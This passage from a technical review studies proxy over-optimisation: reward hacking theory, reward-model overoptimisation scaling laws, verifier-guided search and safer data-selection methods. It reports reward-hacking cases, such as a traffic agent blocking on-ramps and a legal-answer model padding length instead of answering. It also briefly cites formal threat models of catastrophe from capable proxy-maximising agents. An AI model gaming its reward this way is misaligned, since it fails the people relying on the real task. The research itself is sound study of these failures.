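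The second condition may fail for training data, because the amount of fiction cannot fall below zero. In the example, if fiction and dialogue contributed only a tenth as much, performance would keep rising until the other two kinds filled 99% of the budget. The decline also disappears if the optimiser must leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, with a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in the target.

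Of the explanations here, this one applies best to strict quality filters, because its target depends on the whole mixture rather than the average document. It fits Gao's evidence that the filter narrowed the range of text, and the losses Longpre and colleagues found on questions about books. It fits the ImageNet results less well. When Bilmes and colleagues held the mixture of classes fixed in one comparison, the spectral scores still had a strong negative correlation with accuracy. If a missing attribute caused that, it may have been how typical each photograph was of its class, but it was not class balance. The theorem also assumes that more of every attribute is always better, which is true of useful topics but not of garbled text.

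### Correlation under a reference distribution

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations a base policy produces. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy did. This is a stricter test than over-optimisation, since performance can fall well below its peak and still beat the base policy.

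In their traffic example, a program controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. In normal traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. The program, trained to maximise average speed, learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway moving fast but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in normal traffic contained no information about it.

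Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the possible damage, and it has a simple form for a filter. Measure the proxy and the target in standard deviations from the pool's average, and let z be the average proxy score of the documents that a filter keeps. The proxy can be split into r times the target plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the target over the pool. Selection can shift the average of the remainder only so far, and how far depends on how much the selected documents differ from the pool as a whole. If the filter keeps a share f, the average target is at least

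(1/r) × [z − √((1 − r²)(1/f − 1))].

Suppose that the scores are normally distributed and r = 0.9. Keeping half the pool guarantees an average target at least 0.40 standard deviations above the pool's. The guarantee rises to 0.59 when 20% is kept and falls to 0.50 at 10%. At 1% the formula gives −1.9, so it can't rule out harm. If the correlation is below about 0.6, no share gives a positive guarantee. These figures are worst cases, so a negative value doesn't mean that harm will occur. If the target is also normally distributed, keeping the top 1% gives an average 2.4 standard deviations above the pool's.

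The guarantee does not require the error to be independent of the target, but it concerns the average value of the selected documents. Applying it to whole subsets instead shows that a correlation study reveals little about direct optimisation. In the invented pool of 100 examples from the discussion of diversity scores, only about one in 1,400 random six-example subsets contains four or more noise examples. If a developer chose only from these rare subsets, a correlation of 0.9 among random subsets would guarantee an improvement only if the score rose by more than 16 standard deviations. Bilmes and colleagues raise essentially this objection to the correlations that Jung and colleagues found for G-Vendi.

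*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction between a correlation among observed outcomes and the result of choosing a policy to maximise the proxy. It adds that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the target.

### The surrogate paradox

Medical statisticians met a similar problem in clinical trials. A surrogate endpoint is something doctors can measure sooner or more easily than the outcome they care about, such as tumour growth in place of death from cancer. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

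A well-known case involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, patients with more of these irregularities are more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed the irregularities. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports a trial that gave 1,498 such patients either one of two drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Of these deaths, 43 in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group were from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were meant to prevent. The trial did not establish why more patients died on the drugs.

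Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways in which the paradox can arise:

- The treatment harms the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate.
- Something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome, and so creates the association between them.
- The treatment improves the surrogate in some patients, but a better surrogate helps different patients.

The last is the least obvious. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can occur even if the treatment raises the surrogate on average and a higher surrogate improves the outcome on average. Suppose that in half the patients, a drug raises the surrogate by 2 units, but the surrogate has no effect on their health. In the other half, it lowers the surrogate by 1 unit, and each unit of surrogate improves health by 1 unit. On average, the drug raises the surrogate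 by 0.5 units and each unit of surrogate improves health by 0.5 units, but the drug lowers average health by 0.5 units.

An algorithm that maximises a diversity score could replace text on an ordinary topic with garbled text. This would raise the score, because adding garbled text increases it a lot and dropping the topic reduces it only a little. But the model would learn nothing from the garbled text and would perform worse without the topic.

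*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the paradox. They translate directly to data selection if the "treatment" is to build subsets by direct optimisation instead of indirect sampling:

- With either method, subsets with higher scores train better models.
- Optimisation shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards, not just its average.
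- At the same score, an optimised subset trains a model at least as good as a sampled subset does.

None of these conditions assumes anything about how examples interact, because performance is a property of the whole subset. That makes the medical framework more useful for diversity scores than the models of individual documents. But researchers can't use it to predict anything in advance. They have to train models on both kinds of subset to find out whether the conditions hold, and an optimiser may produce scores that no sampled subset reaches, which leaves no sampled subset to compare at the same score.

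### The shape of the curve and when to stop

An imperfect proxy does not always make performance decline. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the target plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so stricter selection does no harm. More generally, if each document's value does not depend on the other documents selected, and expected value never falls as the score rises, a stricter threshold does harm only by leaving too little text.

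Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, mainly study best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and a scoring model picks the one with the highest proxy score. They describe four ways the true quality of the chosen response can change as n, and with it the optimisation pressure, increases: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

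Their theorem covers selection methods in which more pressure shifts the choice smoothly and consistently towards higher proxy scores, as best-of-n does. According to the theorem, the curve changes direction at most once for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. A small calculation shows that this claim is too broad. In it, all possible responses are ranked by proxy score, and the true reward is 1 within certain ranges of the ranking and 0 elsewhere.

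| Responses sampled (n) | Good responses rank between 50% and 90% | Good responses rank below 30% or between 80% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The first pattern rises and then falls. The second falls, rises and falls again, even though it meets the theorem's stated conditions. The theorem needs the further condition that the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Best-of-n sampling then adds no further changes of direction, so it cannot create a peak if the average true reward always rises with the proxy score.

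When the curve has a single peak, there is a definite place to stop. Khalaf and colleagues call it the hacking threshold, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for it using examples with both proxy and true scores. The threshold is where the slope of the expected true reward reaches zero. For best-of-n, with X as the chosen response's position in the proxy ranking (between 0 and 1), this happens when

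E[r(X) × (1/n + log X)] = 0,

where r(X) is the true reward. Since log X averages −1/n, the equation says that the true reward and log X have stopped being correlated among the chosen responses. In the table's first pattern, that point comes at n ≈ 3.2. So a correlation can locate the peak after all, provided that researchers measure it on selected examples and not on the original distribution.

Raising a quality filter's threshold improves the average quality of the remaining documents as long as the documents it removes next are worse than that average. The average peaks when the two are equal. In the mixed-error example, this happens at a score of about 3, where both are close to 1.45.

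Both rules require someone to know or estimate the true value of individual items. A person can judge a response on its own, but a document's value depends on the rest of the training set, which both rules ignore. Best-of-n fits data selection better if a developer draws n whole subsets and keeps the one with the highest diversity score, but estimating the true reward then takes a training run for each subset. Choosing among n subsets also optimises the score only lightly compared with a greedy algorithm, which the theorem does not cover.

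A developer can still train models at several levels of strictness and stop when performance starts to fall. This is safe if the curve has only one peak. The developer could stop too early in the log-normal case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated, where performance later rises again and exceeds its first peak.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI systems. They argue that the errors in a real objective are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome, so a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation. They also conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. In the formal model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of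 information about the true reward. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a little information allows for some proxy that improves on current performance.

Maier and colleagues are right that independence is a strong assumption, and that a favourable theorem is worth little when nobody has checked its premises. The premises of the unfavourable theorems need checking too. A fall below the pool's average requires errors related to the target or interactions between documents, and the omitted-attribute result requires an omission that does serious damage. Data selection also differs from the systems Maier and colleagues worry about, because the pool is finite and a bad choice produces a poor model that developers can test and discard. Developers can look for the point where performance starts to fall by measuring it at increasing levels of selection pressure, though only at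 scales where they can afford to train more than one model.

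## Over-optimisation measured in reward models, reinforcement learning and search

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new responses. The score is a proxy, and what people would prefer is the target. Researchers can increase the optimisation pressure on a reward model in many small steps, and if they choose the target themselves, they can measure it at every step. The resulting curves are much smoother than the six points of Gao's filter experiment or the scatter of ImageNet subsets.

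### A gold model in place of human judges

Leo Gao, who ran that filter experiment, worked out the standard design with John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracing a whole curve with human judges would take too many comparisons, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the standard for a good response. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels.

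They then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, while reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters step by step so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(p/p₀) over the responses the optimised model produces, where p is the probability it gives a response and p₀ is the probability the original model gave it. For best-of-n,

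KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Wahi cites a 2025 proof that this expression is an upper bound in general. It is exact when no two responses tie.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with the original model's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the initial gain and β sets how fast the gain erodes. Their values depend on the proxy and on the method. The best-of-n formula is a parabola with its peak at d = α/(2β), the same shape as the invented curve used earlier to show three different correlations. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives these scores:

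| Responses sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 147. Sampling 16 responses gives 90% of the maximum gain, and sampling 1,000 instead of 147 loses only 5% of it. A noisy experiment that stopped at 1,000 responses could easily miss the decline.

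In the reinforcement-learning formula, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. With the same two constants, the peak would be at d ≈ 20, a KL divergence of about 400. The fitted constants differ between the methods, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good because Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later sampled up to 60,000 responses. By contrast, they chose the reinforcement-learning formula after trying several on the data they already had. They don't expect that formula to hold near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

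### Larger proxies, more data and other changes

Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, while β fell as the proxy grew. A modest change in β can have a large effect. In the worked example, halving β to 0.125 doubles the peak score and moves the peak from 147 responses to about 24 million.

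More training comparisons also helped, though the constants followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Training once on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

The researchers also compared language models of two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

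KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. One reason is that training can change a model in ways that affect neither score, which increases KL divergence without optimising the proxy score any further. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the curves for the two methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

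Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy's scores become less reliable as optimisation moves the responses further from those it learned from. Heavy-tailed errors could also cause a decline, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

A gold score can also differ from human judgement. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top response among 100 was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and the top response among 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with 0.55. The gold model therefore gave the pothole a higher score than the correct answer. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

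### Tests of the curve in later work

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They used GPT-4 to judge the models' summaries of Reddit posts. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the model's KL divergence from its starting point increased, and the largest models were less prone to the decline. When the training settings allowed a large divergence, quality usually peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

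The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but a parabola in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues also checked how accurately each trained model could tell preferred responses from rejected ones. Among models of the same size, that accuracy had no visible relationship with summary quality.

A more recent test concerns retraining the proxy. Developers often collect fresh comparisons during training and use them to update the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to predict the effect. Suppose that training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, and that α and β stay the same in each. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

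d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 20, four rounds would raise the gold score to about 12, compared with 5 for a single round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 70 million and 160 million. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and fell below the original model's. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The most reliable approach was to train each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the language model from its original state. Larger proxies did better too.

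But the improvements from retraining levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Even where the average proxy and gold scores had moved closer together, the distributions of the two scores moved apart again at high divergences.

The formula's assumptions also look doubtful. It assumes that distances add up from round to round, as they do when each round continues from the previous model. In the version of the experiment that worked this way, the language model over-optimised in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Later gains evidently depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

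### Search with an imperfect verifier

A proxy can also guide a search for solutions. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, had language models solve mathematics problems one step at a time. At each step, the model generated several continuations, a second model called a verifier scored the partial solutions, and the search extended only the highest-scoring ones. They compared this with sampling whole solutions independently, without a verifier. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

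Search started ahead but fell behind as it produced more solutions. On grade-school problems, search with one kind of verifier led by more than 20 percentage points with a single solution but trailed by about 5 points with 32. On competition problems, search with another kind of verifier fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The deficit was generally larger on harder problems and on difficulty levels missing from the verifier's training.

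In most of these results, the coverage of search kept rising, but more slowly than that of independent sampling, so they do not show over-optimisation in the strict sense. In a second test, which comes closer, the researchers kept eight partial solutions at each step but chose them from a growing number of candidates, which made selection stricter. Coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell.

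In 77% to 89% of the failed searches analysed, the model had produced partial solutions that could still have led to the right answer, but the verifier ranked all of them too low. Independent sampling avoids this error because it discards nothing. Coverage somewhat overstates its usefulness, though, because a user would still have to recognise the correct solution among the 32.

### How often reinforcement learning shows a decline

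Studies that set out to find a rise and fall in true reward may make the pattern seem more common than it is. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often it occurs by generating many different small decision problems, such as finding a route across a grid. For each problem, they drew two random reward functions, one of which served as the true reward. They mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to distant from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward.

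The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure includes every drop, however small, and depends on the mix of problems and proxies the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate for real systems. But it shows that optimising an imperfect proxy often causes no decline, even at maximum optimisation pressure.

Their explanation is geometric. They represent each policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and any reward increases steadily in one direction across it. Optimisation moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch always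 raises the true reward, but moving along the side may not.

A triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 6) shows this. The proxy is x + y, the true reward is x, and the starting point is (0.5, 0.5). The steepest route goes diagonally to (2, 2) on the sloping side, which raises the true reward from 0.5 to 2. From there, the proxy can rise only along the side towards (0, 6), climbing from 4 to 6 while the true reward falls from 2 to 0.

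Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this. A developer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ should stop optimising when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the triangle, the angle is 45 degrees and the steepest rate is √2, so the cut-off is 1. The proxy's rate is √2 on the diagonal and about 0.45 along the side, so optimisation stops at (2, 2), just before the true reward declines.

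The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. Because the rule uses only the angle, it has to allow for the worst case, so it often stops while further optimisation would still help. In the triangle, for example, if the true reward were y instead of x, its angle to the proxy would be the same and the rule would again stop at (2, 2). Continuing to (0, 6) would have raised the true reward from 2 to 6. If the developer underestimates the angle, the rule may also fail to prevent a decline.

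### Choosing the best of many independent attempts

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested whether selection alone could cause over-optimisation, without an agent repeatedly revising its work to raise a score. A language model wrote programs to find DNA motifs, short patterns that particular proteins bind to. The proxy was a program's score on a small test with 15 proteins, and the target was its accuracy on a separate benchmark with 53.

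Smith collected 114 programs written with one prompt and 83 written with another, each in a single, independent attempt. For each set, Smith simulated drawing N programs at random and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and repeated this 5,000 times for each N. As N increased, the chosen program's average benchmark score fell for the first set but rose and then levelled off for the second.

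The fall came from one program, which had the highest proxy score in its set but did badly on the benchmark. A random half of the set includes that program half the time, and selection by proxy score picks it whenever it is included. The result shows that selection can over-optimise without any revision, but one bad program in one of two sets is weak evidence of how often this happens. The program that scored highest on the benchmark, at 0.876, had an unremarkable proxy score of 0.802.

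Revision could also lower benchmark scores. In one run, the agent's programs scored 0.816 on the benchmark early, 0.844 midway and 0.699 late, while the proxy score rose to the highest in the study. In another run, later programs did better on the benchmark. Smith also tried three open-source systems that evolve populations of programs. Their final programs had nearly perfect proxy scores but reached only about 0.58 to 0.60 on the benchmark or found no motifs in real data, although programs from the middle of the same runs worked well.

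### Tracking the correlation during training

If over-optimisation begins when a proxy stops tracking its target, monitoring the correlation between them during training might give a warning. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, recorded this correlation while training an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correct answers.

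The proxy score rose steadily while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most of the trained model's responses contained no answer, and the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The instructions put the answer on the last line, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. Because the proxy kept rewarding extra length beyond that limit, the model often ran out of space before reaching the last line. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell how far the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

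The correlation stayed near zero during training and ended at −0.02. It gave no useful warning because there was no strong relationship to break down. A check on ordinary responses would probably have ruled out this proxy from the start.

The target measure also had a weakness. It gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model answered 50% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, for an average of +0.10. After training, it answered about 7% correctly and 4% wrongly, for an average of +0.03. Accuracy therefore fell by about 43 percentage points, but the average score fell by only 0.07 on a scale from −1 to +1. Even a correlation measured among selected responses can locate a peak only if the target measure reflects the harm.

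### Distance and cost in data selection

The share of documents a quality filter keeps determines exactly how far the selected data is from the pool. If the filter keeps every document above a threshold, the KL divergence of the selected documents from the pool is log(1/f), where f is the share kept. This is 0.69 for keeping half, 2.3 for a tenth and 4.6 for a hundredth. By this measure, keeping the top tenth applies as much optimisation pressure as taking the best of 26 responses, and keeping the top hundredth applies as much as taking the best of about 270.

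The same measure is almost useless for diversity scores, because they rate whole subsets. Any method that always returns the same 10% of ImageNet has a KL divergence of about 416,000 from random choice, because there are so many possible subsets. Maximising the Vendi score and maximising facility location therefore have the same divergence, yet Bilmes and colleagues found that the two kinds of subset trained very different classifiers. Wahi points out more generally that distance alone cannot rank methods by their vulnerability. A method can move far in directions where the proxy stays accurate, or move slightly and reach a point where the proxy is wrong. For diversity scores, the proxy value itself, or how thoroughly the algorithm searches for the maximum, is a better measure of optimisation pressure.

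Data selection has no curves as detailed as those for reward models, mainly because each level of pressure needs its own training run. With a reward model, researchers can sample and score 1,000 responses to each prompt, then calculate the result for every n up to 1,000 without generating anything more. A single reinforcement-learning run passes through every level of pressure, so they only need to save the model along the way. In data selection, variation between training runs could also hide a decline as gentle as the one between 147 and 1,000 responses.

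The fitted constants do not transfer to data selection, and there is no reason to expect a filter's curve to be a parabola. The benefit of larger proxies and more comparisons might carry over to quality classifiers, because they also learn from examples. The Vendi score is a fixed formula, so the benefit cannot carry over to it directly, though a larger embedding model might supply better vectors.

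Selecting training data from a fixed pool is more like best-of-n sampling than reinforcement learning, because selection and best-of-n can choose only among items that already exist. Reinforcement learning can train a model to frequently produce responses that the original model would almost never have produced. Generating new training examples to raise a score is similar to reinforcement learning, because the generator may produce high-scoring errors that no existing pool contains.

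## How to check a proxy before optimising it, and selection methods that avoid the decline

Before maximising a score over a whole pool, a developer can check at small scale whether performance is still rising at the scores the selection algorithm will reach. The ImageNet study by Bilmes and colleagues is a good model for this, because they deliberately filled in the range between the lowest and highest scores they could produce. With some additions, their approach becomes a procedure of six steps:

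1. Build subsets across the whole attainable range of the score. The highest scores should come from the algorithm that will do the real selection, run at several strengths.
2. Hold the subsets' size fixed, then their balance of classes or topics, then the training budget.
3. Train a model on each subset, and repeat some runs with different random seeds to measure the noise.
4. Plot performance against the score before computing a correlation, using a different symbol for each way of building subsets.
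5. If the plot suggests a peak, test the slope on each side of it.
6. Repeat the experiment at a second scale, with a larger model or a longer training run.

A check of a proxy should control for subset size, because some scores rise with it. When Bilmes and colleagues plotted subsets of 5%, 10% and 20% of ImageNet together, the Vendi scores fell into a separate band for each size. A correlation across all the subsets would therefore partly reflect their size.

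The training budget affects how large the differences between subsets look. Classifiers trained long enough on the worst subsets began to overfit and lost accuracy, while those trained on the best subsets were still improving at 32 million images. Bilmes and colleagues tuned the learning-rate schedule separately for each budget so that a poor schedule would not make a subset look bad.

The second scale matters because the best filter threshold can change with compute and model size. Each trial should also repeat its data about as often as the full run will.

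### Why random subsets are not enough

Large random subsets are too alike to test a proxy, although drawing them and correlating their scores with performance would be much easier. Suppose 30% of the images in ImageNet show animals. In 95% of random subsets of 128,000 images, the share would be within about a quarter of a percentage point of 30%. The same averaging applies to every other common feature of the pool, so the subsets' scores hardly vary, and neither does the performance of models trained on them.

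Within a cluster as tight as the one Bilmes and colleagues found on ImageNet, a correlation between score and performance mostly reflects noise from training. Random subsets are still worth including because they show the size of that noise and give a baseline that any selection method should beat.

### A peak hidden by a positive correlation

The ten subsets in this table are invented. All have the same size, class balance and training budget.

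| How the subset was built | Score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy minimisation | 10 | 41 |
| Greedy minimisation from a random start | 20 | 47 |
| Adding similar examples | 30 | 51 |
| Random | 49 | 59 |
| Random | 50 | 58 |
| Random | 51 | 58 |
| Even sampling across clusters | 60 | 61 |
| Greedy maximisation, weak | 70 | 60 |
| Greedy maximisation, medium | 80 | 57 |
| Greedy maximisation, strong | 90 | 52 |

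The Pearson correlation over all ten subsets is a decent 0.66, but a straight line through the points predicts an accuracy of about 61% at a score of 90. The true figure is 52%, worse than any random subset. The three random subsets alone have a correlation of −0.87, although accuracy generally rises with the score in that part of the range.

A plot would show the peak near 60. It would also show that greedy maximisation produced all three subsets beyond the peak, so a difference in construction method cannot explain the decline.

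### Testing for a peak

Researchers in other fields often look for a peak by fitting a quadratic curve, y = a + bx + cx², and checking whether c is significantly negative. A negative c shows only that the curve bends downwards, which also happens when performance levels off.

Suppose that scores of 1 to 4 give accuracies of 40, 50, 56 and 59, and scores of 5 to 10 all give 60. A quadratic fitted to these accuracies has a highly significant squared term (p ≈ 0.001). The curve peaks at a score of about 7 and then drops by 4 points, although the accuracies never fall. This happens because the curve has to bend to fit the steep early gains, and a quadratic can't level off and stay flat.

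*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) proposes a test that avoids this problem. It fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values, without forcing them to meet. There is a peak if the first slope is positive, the second is negative and both are statistically significant. In the example that levels off, the second slope is never negative, wherever the data are split.

The recommended rule for choosing the break, which Simonsohn calls "Robin Hood", moves it to strengthen the evidence for the weaker line while weakening the evidence for the stronger one. In Simonsohn's simulations, the simple option of putting the break at the highest point of a fitted quadratic was the least effective.

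In the table of ten subsets, a break just above 60 gives slopes of about +0.4 and −0.4 points of accuracy per point of score. The rise is clear, but the fall is estimated from only three subsets. Fitting those three alone gives p ≈ 0.09 for the fall, while a single regression that estimates the noise from all ten subsets, as Simonsohn does, gives p ≈ 0.002. Moving the break to just below 60 adds a fourth subset to the falling side, and fitting that side alone then gives p = 0.04. When the result depends this much on such choices, the developer should train on several more high-scoring subsets.

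An earlier paper, *With or Without U?*, also called the usual test flawed and derived another. Simonsohn objects that such tests still assume the true relationship is quadratic. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) reanalysed a psychology paper that had used a quadratic to argue that people are most creative when they use AI moderately. About 38% of participants were near the bottom of the seven-point scale for AI use and fewer than 10% were near the top, so the steep rise at the bottom largely determined the curve's shape at the top. The two-lines test found no significant peak (p = 0.81).

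Yair Heller found a case in which the two-lines test reported false peaks about 20% of the time because the data were noisier in one segment than in the other. Simonsohn fixed this with robust standard errors, which allow the noise to vary. The fix matters for data selection if models trained on extreme subsets vary more from run to run.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who shared Heller's example, called the whole hypothesis-testing framework unconvincing in *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017). A developer can reasonably care more about the size of the fall and its margin of error than about whether p is below 0.05.

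### Sampling by quality instead of taking the top

A developer who finds a peak can stop optimising the score before reaching it, much as one might stop reinforcement learning early. The developer can also switch to another score, such as facility location, or change the original score's similarity function to a Gaussian kernel. Researchers have also tried selection methods that optimise a score less strongly or combine it with others.

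Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, tested a softer way of selecting by quality. They asked GPT-3.5 to compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four criteria, then trained a smaller model to turn the judgements into ratings. From a pool of 260 billion tokens, they selected 30 billion, either by taking the top-rated documents or by drawing documents at random with probability proportional to

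exp(rating / τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the ratings affect selection. At τ = 0 the method selects only the highest-rated documents, and at very high temperatures the ratings have almost no effect. With τ = 2 and ratings scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a document two standard deviations above average is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one.

The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection. The model trained on randomly selected data averaged 44.9% accuracy on ten tasks and had a perplexity of 8.96 on held-out text (lower perplexity is better).

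| Criterion | Accuracy, top-rated | Accuracy, sampled (τ = 2) | Perplexity, top-rated | Perplexity, sampled (τ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 | 10.53 | 8.90 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 | 10.56 | 8.91 |
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 | 10.59 | 8.91 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 | 11.54 | 8.93 |

Taking the top-scoring texts gave worse results than random selection on two of the four criteria, while sampling did at least slightly better than random on all four. For educational value, the two methods had equal averages, but only sampling improved results on all ten tasks. The model trained on that sample did about as well as one trained on 50% more text, selected at random.

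Sampling reduces the harm from misranking, because an overrated document gains less from its rating, and from similarity, because the selection stays more varied. Wettig and colleagues show that sampling approximates training a model on random text and then using reinforcement learning to steer it towards highly rated text, with τ as the weight of a KL-divergence penalty.

The new proxy is GPT-3.5's judgement, which has its own errors. For example, some pages about schools and universities got high ratings for educational value without teaching anything. The developer also has to choose τ, and Wettig and colleagues tried only two values between the extremes.

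### Combining scores

In *QuaDMix*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) searched for the best way to combine three quality classifiers with a balance of 26 subject areas. Each subject has its own classifier weights and its own rule for how often to include a document of a given rank, making 182 settings in all.

To find good settings, the researchers drew 3,000 random combinations and trained a one-million-parameter model on a billion tokens selected by each. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the small model's loss from the settings, used it to score 100,000 more combinations, and averaged the best ten. Finally, they trained models with 530 million parameters on 500 billion tokens each and tested them on nine tasks.

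| Selection from RefinedWeb | Tokens kept (billions) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 500 | 32.3 |
| Best single classifier, top documents | 30 | 37.4 |
| QuaDMix | 30 | 39.0 |
| QuaDMix, looser | 90 | 36.8 |
| QuaDMix, looser still | 180 | 35.1 |

The strictest selection did best, although the model made about 17 passes over it. For a model this small, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that this repetition adds only about 0.005 bits per byte to the loss. Liu and colleagues did not report results for a selection smaller than 30 billion tokens, so it is unclear whether accuracy peaks at that size.

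The QuaDMix paper presents the method as a balance of quality and diversity, but most of the gain seems to come from combining the classifiers. Tuning the settings with only one classifier at a time gave average accuracies of 35.2, 37.4 and 37.3, close to the 35.5, 37.4 and 36.7 from simply taking each classifier's top documents. QuaDMix therefore mainly addresses misranking, since a document that one classifier overrates may score poorly with the others. The subject settings are meant to stop the filter from narrowing the mix of topics. The new proxy is a tiny model's predicted loss on a set of instructions and answers.

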